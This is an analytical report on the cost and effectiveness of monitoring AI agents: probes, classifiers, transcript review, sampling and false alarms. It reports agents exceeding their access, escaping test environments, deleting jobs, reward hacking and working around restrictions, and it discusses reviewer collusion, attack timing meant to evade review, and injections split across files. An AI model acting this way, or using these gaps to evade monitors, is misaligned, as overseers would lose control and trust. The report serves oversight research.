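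For an agent, limiting the number of escalations only loosely limits spending, because later checks read a longer transcript and so cost more. The guarantee also assumes that cases are independent, which is rarely true of successive actions in one session.

Escalation can happen within the probe itself, without a second language model. *Beyond Linear Probes* describes a probe that starts with the simple weighted sum and adds terms for combinations of activations only when the score is ambiguous. Even difficult cases then take very little computation, but no stronger model reviews them.

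### A small classifier that reads text

Customers without access to activations can still train a small classifier on transcripts. Belenky, Itria and Johns (*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, 2026) built one to detect reward hacking, in which an agent meets the literal requirements of a task by cheating, for example by faking the output of a test. They trained an encoder, a model that converts text into a short list of numbers, on records of agents doing command-line tasks. A linear probe then uses these numbers, instead of the agent's activations, to detect cheating. The encoder has 14 million parameters and runs on a laptop.

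The researchers compared the small classifier with GPT-5.4 as a reviewer model. On the same 442 transcripts, with thresholds that flagged 5% of honest sessions, the classifier caught 91% of the hacks and GPT-5.4 caught 71%. The classifier had an advantage because it had trained on thousands of transcripts from the same collection, while GPT-5.4 had only written instructions. The paper's headline figure of 83% for the classifier comes from a larger test that also includes agents that were told to cheat but didn't.

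Belenky and colleagues estimate that their classifier costs about a ten-thousandth as much per transcript as GPT-5.4. This rough calculation compares about one cent at GPT-5.4's list price with the cost of the electricity used by a laptop, and leaves out the cost of training and hardware. The saving is smaller compared with cheaper reviewer models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which could read the same 10,000 tokens for a tenth of a cent. An operator would therefore need a very large number of transcripts to recover the cost of building a custom classifier.

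The classifier also depends heavily on the agent's written reasoning. With the reasoning included, it scored a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen honest session 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure fell to 62% when the researchers removed the reasoning. Retraining the encoder on transcripts without reasoning raised it only to 76%, while the language models that the dataset's creators tested still reached 92%. When Claude Haiku reworded the reasoning in 30 hacks that the classifier had caught, the classifier missed 7 of them.

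A classifier like this reads at most 4,096 tokens, or 2% of the 100-action session. It also could not replace the one in auto mode, whose input deliberately excludes the agent's explanations.

### Scanning what agents read

Monitors can also check what an agent reads. Auto mode's probe for injected instructions runs on Anthropic's servers and scans files, web pages, command output and responses from external tools. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the text as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. The agent still gets the result, so a false alarm is less disruptive than a blocked action.

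Each tool result needs scanning only once, so the cost depends on how much new text the tools return, not on how often the agent re-reads it. In the 100-action session, the tools return 150,000 tokens, which is 1.4% of the number the agent reads.

Anthropic calls its scanner a probe but doesn't specify whether it reads activations or text. If it reuses the agent model's activations, the extra cost is close to zero. If a separate model reads every tool result, the cost is 75 cents, or 10% of the agent's bill, at the agent model's prices, and 2% of the bill at a fifth of those prices. Instructions to the scanner would add to the cost, especially if most tool results are short. Customers of a closed model can build the text-reading version themselves.

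Scanning each result separately can also miss an attack that is split across several results. Cunningham and colleagues describe jailbreaks that scatter pieces of a harmful request across the functions of a program and tell the model to put them together. An attacker could likewise spread an injected instruction over several files that each look harmless. A probe on the agent's activations has some protection against this, because the activations for the last file also depend on the earlier ones. A text scanner would need to re-read the earlier files, so its cost would grow the way the agent's does.

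### From chat misuse to agents

Nearly all the evidence for probes and cascades comes from chat misuse, where a person asks a model for something forbidden. Agent sessions are usually much longer. Cunningham and colleagues truncated conversations at 20,000 tokens when they compared probe designs, while the median model call in GitHub Copilot has a prompt of 68,000 tokens. The Gemini results suggest that a probe can do well on short prompts but fail badly at lengths it wasn't trained on.

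Longer transcripts also make each escalation in a cascade more expensive. An escalation rate of 5.5% is cheap in chat because the expensive monitor reads only one exchange. In the 100-action session, suppose the reviewer has the same prices as the agent and reads the full transcript without a cache. Escalating 5.5% of actions would then cost 41% of the agent's bill, and escalating 10% would cost 74%.

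An operator could instead review each flagged session once, at the end. But each action in a session gives the probe another chance to raise a false alarm. Gao calculates that a false-alarm rate of 5% per check becomes 40% over 10 checks and 64% over 20, if the errors are independent. At 5.5% per action, 99.7% of harmless 100-action sessions would be flagged, and the cascade would save almost nothing. To escalate only 5.5% of those sessions, the probe could flag no more than about 0.06% of their actions. Real errors tend to cluster in the same sessions, so fewer sessions would be flagged, but the operator has to measure how many fewer.

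Gao also tested whether a probe could predict when an agent would obey an injected instruction. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and made ten attempts at each case in AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection. The probe did well by the usual measure, with a 92% chance of scoring a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one. But with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced them in 19% to 20%. Gao had planned on at least 40 unsafe cases and considers the sample too small for a conclusive result. The test does show that a good ranking score is a poor guide to how a probe will perform at the strict thresholds that monitoring requires.

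Setting a threshold that keeps false alarms rare takes a lot of harmless data. By Gao's formula, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. For a rate below 0.05%, the share of queries that Anthropic's final system refused, the operator needs about 6,000. If the operator cares about false alarms per session, all the actions in one session count as a single case. A large provider can easily collect 6,000 sessions, but a company with a few agents may take months, and may have changed models by then.

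The definition of harm may be the hardest thing to carry over from chat to agents. Instructions for making nerve gas are dangerous no matter who asks for them, so developers can label examples from the text alone. But deleting a branch of a code repository is harmful only if the user didn't want it deleted. Most of the overeager actions that auto mode missed were of this kind. An agent's activations reflect the user's request as well as the action, so a probe might learn to tell wanted actions from unwanted ones. It would need many labeled examples, and real ones are scarce.

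## Reviewing whole transcripts after the fact

Someone reviewing a transcript after the fact can take into account what happened next, whereas a blocking check has to judge an action before anyone knows its effects. AI companies use after-the-fact review mainly on their own internal agents, which write code and help with model training and safety research. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research center GovAI, describes the worry that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers never intended, could use its access to this work to sabotage the company's efforts to reduce AI risks.

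### From the log to a human reader

The company logs what its agents read, think and do. A reviewer model goes through the logs and flags anything suspicious. A filter then discards common kinds of false alarm, and a person reads what remains and decides how to respond.

Anthropic described its own review pipeline in a February 2026 risk report. For more than 90% of employees, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code made. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed common false alarms and summarized the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, or about one for every 500 flagged cases.

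Nearly all of the model spending goes on the first reading. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that one reviewer flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read, and that the filter discarded 95% of those flags. If the filter re-reads every flagged transcript at the reviewer's price, it adds only about 1% to the cost of the first reading, but the last step is limited by the researchers' time.

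Filtering can also screen out real problems. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from that April, twice deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster by mistake. The reviewer flagged both incidents, but the filter did not pass them on, probably because Anthropic designed it to prioritize more dangerous behavior.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes an early version of the summaries, which Anthropic used to look for misuse of agents that operate a computer. A model summarizes each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together and reports on the overall pattern, with references to examples that a person can check. This can expose a click farm, for instance, where each click looks innocent by itself. Human raters judged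 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine whether the interaction was harmful.

At the illustrative prices used for the 100-action session, reading 200 summaries of 300 tokens each costs 30 cents. Producing them costs more, because a model has to read the full text first. That cost also depends on what counts as an interaction. Sumers and colleagues summarize pairs of one prompt and one response, and in an agent session each prompt repeats the whole history. If an operator summarized every call separately, the cost would again grow with the square of the session's length.

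Reviewing transcripts after the fact requires logs. A security blogger's summary of Anthropic's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a case in which an employee whose usage Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. A subagent deleted a large number of jobs, and people found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

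### What waiting saves

A reviewer that runs after the session ends can read the transcript once, at batch rates, without delaying the agent. For the 100-action session, this costs about 50 cents, or 7% of the agent's bill.

*Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation* estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 could do a similar task, summarizing 100,000 technical papers, for about $2,000 at batch rates. Reading 100,000 transcripts from sessions like the illustrative one would cost about $50,000 at the same rates, because the transcripts are much longer. Running the agents in those sessions would have cost about $734,000.

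AI companies don't pay list prices for their own models, so these figures only approximate what internal review costs them. They can still save money by running reviews when their machines are less busy, if they can wait for the results. Batch jobs can take up to a day, which is too slow for a company that wants to see serious cases within the hour.

A company can also search old transcripts when it learns of a new problem, whereas a blocking check examines each exchange only once, under the rules in place at the time. From May 2025 to April 2026, outside contractors who rated Anthropic's models had about 133 million exchanges with them without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the transcripts it had kept. The model flagged 62, not counting deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse.

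Some attacks can be identified only by looking at many requests over time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company has caught several such attacks, in which someone used a stolen account or key against the customer who owned it.

### What waiting gives up

After-the-fact review can't stop the action it finds, and even a fast response leaves time for further harm. An agent that acts every two minutes takes 15 more actions in half an hour.

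Anthropic therefore counts this kind of review as a defense against threats it can recover from. It also argues that a misaligned model would probably attack more than once, so that catching the first attempt could prevent the next. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks on each with probability *p*, independently. The model is most likely to attack exactly once if *p* = 1/*n*. Even then, the chance of exactly one attack is only

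(1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1)

which is 44% for three opportunities and approaches 37% as *n* grows. In the remaining 63% of cases, the model attacks either never or at least twice.

The 63% figure makes the argument look stronger than it is, because in more than half of those cases the model never attacks. Among models that do attack, about 58% attack exactly once when *n* is large and *p* = 1/*n*. Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to get *p* exactly right, but a model with a lower *p* that does attack is even more likely to attack only once. The chance of repeated attempts is a good reason to expect some evidence from review, but it doesn't justify relying on review where a single action could do irreversible damage.

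Anthropic moved part of its monitoring from reviewing transcripts to blocking actions after incidents in 2026. In July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during third-party cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterward. The company has since added a classifier to its internal cybersecurity evaluations that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When it detects one, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

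### How much internal traffic the companies review

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. The remaining 0.1% came mostly from custom or local setups. GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, reviewed everything the agents saw and did, including their reasoning. People reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. The monitors had caught agents trying to upload files to the public internet and calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, but had found no sabotage or scheming.

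The 99.9% figure covers only coding agents. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe an outside assessment of the system as of 21 July. Rein works for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Kaufman for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, reports that METR estimated 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. For other internal agents that used OpenAI's programming interface with models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions.

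By late October, OpenAI had extended monitoring across training, evaluations, internal use and some external deployments, according to WebIndia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) now lists activation probes as the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. This resembles the probe-first cascades that Anthropic and Google DeepMind developed to detect misuse in chats.

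Anthropic uses two kinds of reviewer. One reads only completions, the text that the agent's model writes in response to a prompt, including its reasoning. The other reads the prompt as well, and therefore the history of the session. The coverage figures in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* are:

| Internal traffic | What the reviewer reads | Reviewer | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with reasoning, from the most common agent harnesses | Completion only | Claude Opus 4.6 | All |
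| Other completions with reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding harnesses | Prompt and completion | Claude Opus 4.8 | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and completion | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.02% |

Anthropic reported the same percentages in April, when Opus 4.6 did both jobs. The reviewer that read prompts also checked everything the completion-only reviewer had flagged, so the two formed a cascade.

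The cost model predicts this pattern of reading every completion, which is short, but only a sample of the prompts, which are long. In the 100-action session, reading every completion would cost about 2% of the agent's bill, or about 6% if the reviewer also reads 5,000 tokens of instructions from its cache each time. Reading every prompt without a cache would cost 745%. Anthropic does not give cost as its reason, though. Another reason to read every completion is that it contains the agent's reasoning, where a hidden aim is most likely to show.

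The percentages also understate the coverage, because a prompt late in a session contains most of what came before it. Roughly half of all tokens from agent harnesses eventually reached the reviewer that reads prompts.

The August report covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. At the end of August, Anthropic announced it had expanded after-the-fact review to most other internal uses of its frontier agents but gave no new percentages.

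### What a sample sees

Suppose a company reviews a share *s* of model calls, choosing each one independently, and an agent's bad behavior is visible in *k* of its calls. Each call escapes review with probability 1 − *s*, so the chance that the reviewer sees the behavior at least once is:

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

With a 5% sample and 20 calls, that is 64%. With a 0.2% sample and 100 calls, it is 18%.

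| Share of calls reviewed | Visible in 1 call | Visible in 20 calls | Visible in 100 calls | Cost as a share of the agent's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 186% |
| 10% | 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 4% | 18% | 1.5% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.4% | 2% | 0.15% |

*The costs are for the 100-action session, with a reviewer that has the agent's prices, reads the full prompt and has no cache.*

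The value of *k* depends on what the reviewer reads. A single bad command is visible in one call if the reviewer reads only completions, but if it also reads prompts, the command stays visible in every later call until the harness compacts the history. A command followed by 19 calls before compaction then has *k* = 20, and a 5% sample of calls has a 64% chance of including it.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) notes that an earlier system, which reviewed 10% of edits and commands, covered more than 10% of actions because the reviewer had to analyze the whole session up to each sampled action. In the 100-action session, a 10% sample would include 91% of the actions at least once, and a 25% sample would include 97%. The missed actions would mostly be at the end, because few later reviews include them.

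The real figure is about half of all tokens, much lower than 97%. Shorter sessions and compaction would both lower the figure, as would sessions with few consequential tool calls, because only those calls are eligible for the 25% sample. A session with two such calls has a 44% chance of being reviewed at all.

Sampling calls is an expensive way to cover a transcript. Reviewing 25% of the calls in the 100-action session costs 186% of the agent's bill, while reading the entire transcript once costs 14%. Most of the difference comes from rereading the same text. The delay helps here too, because a reviewer working from logs doesn't have to keep pace with the agent. It can review one session's sampled calls in quick succession while its cache is still warm, which would cut the 186% to about 34%.

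The repeated readings can start before the session ends, and they give the reviewer several chances to notice the same action. A single pass at the end takes less compute, but reviewer models tend to miss more in very long transcripts, so it is less effective than its full coverage suggests.

The reviewer may see the behavior without recognizing it. If it recognizes the behavior with probability *r* each time, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − (1 − *s* × *r*)^*k*. With a 5% sample (*s*), 20 calls (*k*) and *r* = 80%, that is 56%, compared with 64% if the reviewer always recognized the behavior. If there is instead an 80% chance that the reviewer recognizes the behavior every time and a 20% chance that it never does, the chance of a flag falls to 51%, because further readings no longer help. After a flag, the filter and the human reader also have to recognize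 the behavior.

The formula also holds only if the company samples individual calls rather than sessions or users. If the company picks 5% of sessions and reads them in full, a behavior confined to one session has a 5% chance of being in the sample, no matter how many calls it takes.

### Choosing the reviewer

The safest reviewer may be an older model, since a new one might share the aims of the agent it reviews. The older model may cost more, though, because newer models have often come with lower prices. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more per token than the later GPT-5 models, and Claude Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million tokens of fresh input, compared with $4 for Opus 5.5. People who propose using older reviewers often assume they are cheaper, which used to be a reasonable guess within one company's range.

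The table gives the cost of one reading of the 200,000-token transcript, before any batch discount.

| Reviewer | Cost of one reading | Overhead for an Opus 5.5 agent | Overhead for a Fable 5.2 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.00 | 27% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.80 | 21% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.60 | 43% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | 3% | 2% |

Reviewing an Opus 5.5 agent's transcripts costs a quarter more with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 5.5. For a Fable 5.2 agent, reviewing with Opus 4.6 is cheaper than with Fable 5.2 but no cheaper than with Opus 5.5.

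An older model may also be a worse judge. In the 2025 pilot report, Claude Sonnet 3.7 caught 50% of a set of subtle, invented attacks at a threshold that flagged about 0.1% of internal traffic. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 caught 91% of attacks described the same way. But Opus 4.5 was also producing about 10,000 flags a week, so some of the improvement may come from a looser threshold.

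Companies have settled this trade-off differently. In 2025, Anthropic usually used the same model as both agent and reviewer. In its tests, this reviewer caught invented attacks about as well as a weaker model did. That result shows the model was competent at reviewing, but not that it would report a copy of itself that shared its aim. By April 2026, Opus 4.6 was reviewing the newer Mythos Preview. Anthropic also tested Claude models in a few simulations where they could overlook bad behavior by another copy. It found nothing concerning, though it considers those scenarios not particularly realistic.

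OpenAI mainly uses its strongest model as the reviewer. Its researchers acknowledge the risk of collusion but say that the misalignment they mostly see is an obsession with completing the task, which gives a reviewer no obvious reason to cover for the agent. They also run several monitors on each transcript, including older models. The older models add some independence to the strongest model's judgment, but each additional reading costs as much as a first one. In the 100-action session, two readings at the agent's prices would cost 27% of the agent's bill.

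Letting the reviewer reason before it answers can also improve its judgment, but uses more compute. Anthropic changed its prompt-reading monitor to reason before giving a verdict instead of giving one immediately. On a test set of 69 successful attacks, detection rose from 70% to 93%, while flags on ordinary internal traffic rose from 0.3% to 1%. If the reviewer writes 2,000 tokens each time, the reasoning adds less than one percentage point to the overhead of a single pass, but 17 points if the reviewer runs on 25 sampled calls.

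*How does information access affect LLM monitors* found that monitors with less information often did better than monitors that saw all of the agent's reasoning and tool calls. With GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor, extracting the relevant material before judging it raised detection of sabotage in one coding test by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best approach. In other settings, extraction was sometimes only competitive with simpler methods. It still requires reading the whole transcript once, but a cheaper model could do that.

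These results fit Anthropic's experience with the completion-only monitor. On test conversations that Anthropic selected for stealthy behavior, the monitor flagged 96% from the agent's reasoning alone. It flagged 72% of single invented completions, which are harder because the monitor has only one chance to detect something. Unlike auto mode's classifier, this monitor depends on what the agent writes about its own actions, so it would be much less useful for an agent whose reasoning revealed nothing.

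A small model trained for the job could lower the price further. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to detect scheming. The trained model did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, that were given only written instructions. An open model from another developer is also less likely to share the agent's aims, though it would have to handle full-length transcripts to replace the reviewers described here.

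### What companies should report

GovAI argues that outsiders can't yet judge how well these systems work. It recommends that companies publish:

- the share of model output they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that get through the pipeline to a human reviewer
- the share of those that the human reviewer then escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection.

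GovAI also wants the synthetic attacks to resemble real ones, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

Companies have reported coverage better than any other figure. Anthropic breaks it down by type of traffic, and OpenAI has given a figure for coding agents. OpenAI also aims to get severe cases to a person within 30 minutes, which is not quite the same as the time from attack to detection.

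Much less is public about what survives the whole pipeline. GovAI criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often a monitor flags synthetic attacks, when later filters may discard the flagged attacks. The April report does include one small test, in which Anthropic inserted five attack transcripts from an internal exercise into a day of traffic and four reached the end of the pipeline. With only five cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. OpenAI reported that its monitor caught everything employees had noticed independently, but GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

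When GovAI wrote, it knew of no companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic that had published information about their after-the-fact review. Google DeepMind has also published a roadmap for monitoring its internal agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outside organizations that will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

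## False alarms, delay and human review

Besides using tokens, a monitor can block harmless work, keep someone waiting or take up a reviewer's time, and someone has to build and test it. If the monitor is cheap to run, any one of these can cost more than the tokens.

### A million checks

In Anthropic's test, auto mode's monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, if a company's agents put one million actions through a similar monitor and nearly all were harmless, it would wrongly block about 4,000.

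The tokens for these checks cost about $7,750, a figure scaled up from the earlier estimate of 31 cents for the 40 checks in a 100-action session. This assumes the classifier's tokens are priced the same as the agent's. Running the agents on the same work would cost about $184,000.

The cost of a wrongful denial depends on who deals with it. Anthropic puts it at "a single retry", because the agent usually finds another way to continue. An average turn costs 7 cents and another check costs less than a cent, so 4,000 retries cost about $320, which is 4% of the monitor's token bill.

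If a person instead spends ten minutes on each denial, at an assumed wage of $60 an hour, the total is $40,000, five times the token bill. Even two minutes per denial would cost slightly more than the tokens. The agent's five-minute cache also expires during a ten-minute wait, and reprocessing an average prompt adds about 63 cents per denial, or $2,500 in all.

Real deployments fall in between. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, three of the seven denials ended with the agent asking the user. If the same share of the 4,000 ended that way, they would take up about $17,000 of people's time. Seven denials are too few to give a reliable share, and some were presumably correct.

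False alarms also tend to cluster. Anthropic attributes repeated blocks mostly to missing information about the user's infrastructure. If the settings don't identify a storage bucket as the company's, the classifier can repeatedly block uploads to it. An administrator can fix that by adding one line to the settings. Clustering matters because Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If errors were independent, three in a row would almost never happen, and a session would need about 5,000 checks to reach 20.

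Auto mode's second stage clears about 81,000 false alarms per million actions for roughly $1,200 in tokens. By this accounting, that would be worth paying even if each false alarm led only to a retry, leaving aside the extra dangerous actions the stage lets through.

*TACT-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents resist users who try to manipulate them. It reports false-block rates of 4.3% and 8.2% for two versions of a guard that has a model check each action that would change something. After a block, agents recovered only about 40% of the time, so a retry is not always enough.

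Tokens can cost more than human review. *StateMirror* (2026), a study of how to catch coding agents' hallucinated tool calls, tested model judges that used 1,900 to 19,200 tokens per action. At $5 per million tokens, checking a million actions would cost $9,500 to $96,000. The higher figure is more than twice the cost of having a person spend ten minutes on each of 4,000 denials.

### Why almost every alert is false

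The share of alerts that are real depends on the base rate *b* (the share of actions that are harmful), the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*.

share of alerts that are real = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The table applies auto mode's 83% detection rate on real overeager actions and its 0.4% false-positive rate to a million checks.

| Harmful actions | Caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
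|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

Catching more harmful actions would barely change the share of alerts that are real. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, catching all 100 harmful actions instead of 83 would raise that share from 2.0% to 2.4%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, a fiftieth of its current level.

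Serious incidents can be far rarer than that. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. These four comprised seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.4% of the 9.2 million, people would have had 36,800 false alarms to read, which would take more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

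An alert can still be worth raising if it is probably false. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for the value of an automated code reviewer's comment, which can also be applied to alerts:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose 2% of alerts are real, checking each one takes $10 of someone's time, and a false alarm does no further harm. An alert is then worth raising if a real one would prevent more than $500 of damage. Deleting a production database would do far more damage than that and overwriting a scratch file would do less, so it makes sense to set a lower threshold for alerts about the database.

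The formula treats each alert separately, but a person who has just dismissed 49 false alarms may read the fiftieth alert less carefully than the first.

### Rationing people's attention

Anthropic tested how carefully people read permission prompts by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and showing each of them one clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that the testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The share that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers had less to lose in a test environment than people working on their own projects, but that doesn't explain why the rate fell as sessions went on.

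Asking people to approve every action is also expensive. At ten seconds per prompt, a million approvals take nearly 2,800 hours, or $167,000 at $60 an hour. That is about four times the cost of spending ten minutes on each of the 4,000 wrongful denials.

Reading whole transcripts is slower still. The finished transcript of the 100-action session is about 150,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need ten hours to read it, which would cost $600. A model priced the same as the agent can read it for $1.

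Companies therefore send people only a few of the flagged cases. Anthropic's pipeline passes about 50 transcripts a week to its AI control researchers, according to the security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. If all 50 were as long as the one above, reading them in full would take 500 hours a week, so the researchers probably rely heavily on summaries and excerpts.

OpenAI's numbers are similar. IT Brief UK reports that the company's internal monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or roughly 46 a week, from tens of millions of coding sessions. Many of those alerts came from OpenAI's own tests, and no real session triggered the highest severity level. The similarity may be a coincidence, or companies may set their alert thresholds according to how many cases their staff can read.

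If agent traffic doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, each case gets less attention or fewer cases reach a person. Anthropic had this problem with the environments it uses to train models. By spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged. Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the process. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

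Most other companies have less experience with this kind of work. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) compare it to work on corporate security teams, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of staff experience burnout. Reviewing an agent can also take specialist knowledge. If a bank's agent rejects a new client, for example, the reviewer has to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend heavier monitoring for agents that could do more damage and lighter monitoring for those that only summarize meeting notes.

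By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have a system that can investigate attacks with minimal or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

### Waiting for a verdict

Each blocking check adds a model call, so the delays add up over a session. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how long its checks take, although Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI tracks the added latency.

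Of the similar monitors researchers have timed, the fastest was a small classifier in *AgentRedBench* (2026) that scans tool results on an ordinary processor. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) and *StepGuard* (2026) use models built as guards, and *Agent-Sentry* (2026) and *AgentBouncer* (2026) use language models as judges. The judges in *StateMirror* were the slowest.

The table applies their delays to the 100-action session with 40 checks, assuming 5.2 seconds per action. This is the sum of the median times for a model call (4.23 seconds) and a tool call (0.97 seconds) in *Held While Waiting* (2026). Without a monitor, the session would last just under nine minutes.

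| Monitor | Delay per check | Delay over 40 checks | Increase in session time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier in *AgentRedBench* | 0.04 s | 2 s | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard, timed in *SAFETY SENTRY* | 0.15 s | 6 s | 1% |
| *StepGuard* | 0.6 s | 24 s | 5% |
| Judge in *Agent-Sentry* | 1.2 s | 48 s | 9% |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 s | 63 s | 12% |
| *AgentBouncer* | about 6 s | 4 min | 47% |
| Judges in *StateMirror* | 14.5–17.7 s | 10–12 min | 112–136% |

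*The monitors ran on different hardware and did different jobs, so the table shows a range rather than a ranking.*

The percentage delay depends as much on the agent's pace as on the monitor's speed. At Alderson's figure of two minutes per action, the same session takes over three hours, and even the slowest judges lengthen it by only 5% to 6%.

*TraceLab* (2026) used public traces of everyday Codex use to measure the delay around each tool call, excluding the time the tool itself took to run. This delay can include waiting for approval. The median was 0.13 seconds and the average 1.11 seconds, so a few long delays account for most of the total. The traces don't show how many of those were waits for approval.

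A monitor's delay depends mostly on how much it writes, even though reading often accounts for more of its token bill. On the same hardware, Llama Guard wrote three tokens per check, while *SAFETY SENTRY* wrote 78, including a reason for its decision, and took ten times as long. Limiting the first verdict to one word therefore saves both time and money. Skipping the model saves even more, as in *Agent-Sentry*, which settles most actions with fast automatic checks and sends only 3.1% to its judge. This cuts the average delay per task from 2.4 seconds to 0.07.

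If someone is waiting, the delay can cost more than the tokens. A million checks at 1.2 seconds each take 333 hours, or $20,000 at $60 an hour, compared with $7,750 for the tokens. The delay and the tokens would cost the same at just under half a second per check. The gap was larger in *AgentBouncer*, which added $0.0036 to the model cost of an average coding task and 48 seconds to the time. If a developer spent those 48 seconds waiting, they would cost 80 cents at the same rate, more than 200 times the extra model cost.

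Agents often run with nobody waiting for the result. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who runs three or four sessions in parallel. He started one agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three proposed code changes. A minute of checking hardly matters in a run like that, but a false alarm that stopped it at 11 p.m. would waste the rest of the night. Claude Code used to end unattended runs after repeated blocks, but now it refuses the blocked action and lets the agent keep working.

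Automated checks can also save time compared with asking a person. Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

### Building and testing a monitor

A monitor costs the same to build whether it checks a thousand actions or a billion. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) proposes finding ways to spend on the order of $10–100 million to produce extremely good monitors for coding agents.

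Much of the money would pay for computing. Apollo Research inserts failures from a library of more than 40 types into real coding sessions, then has models label the results with far more computing power than a monitor could use in deployment. Other models then attack the monitors, which train on the attacks. At full scale, hundreds of attacking teams would compete against hundreds of defending teams.

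In early results, combining the verdicts of several monitors has worked at least as well as more elaborate designs, such as debates between monitors. Training a model specifically for monitoring also brings clear improvements. Using five equally priced monitors costs five times as much per check as using one, while training costs money mainly at the start, so training suits deployments with a very large number of checks.

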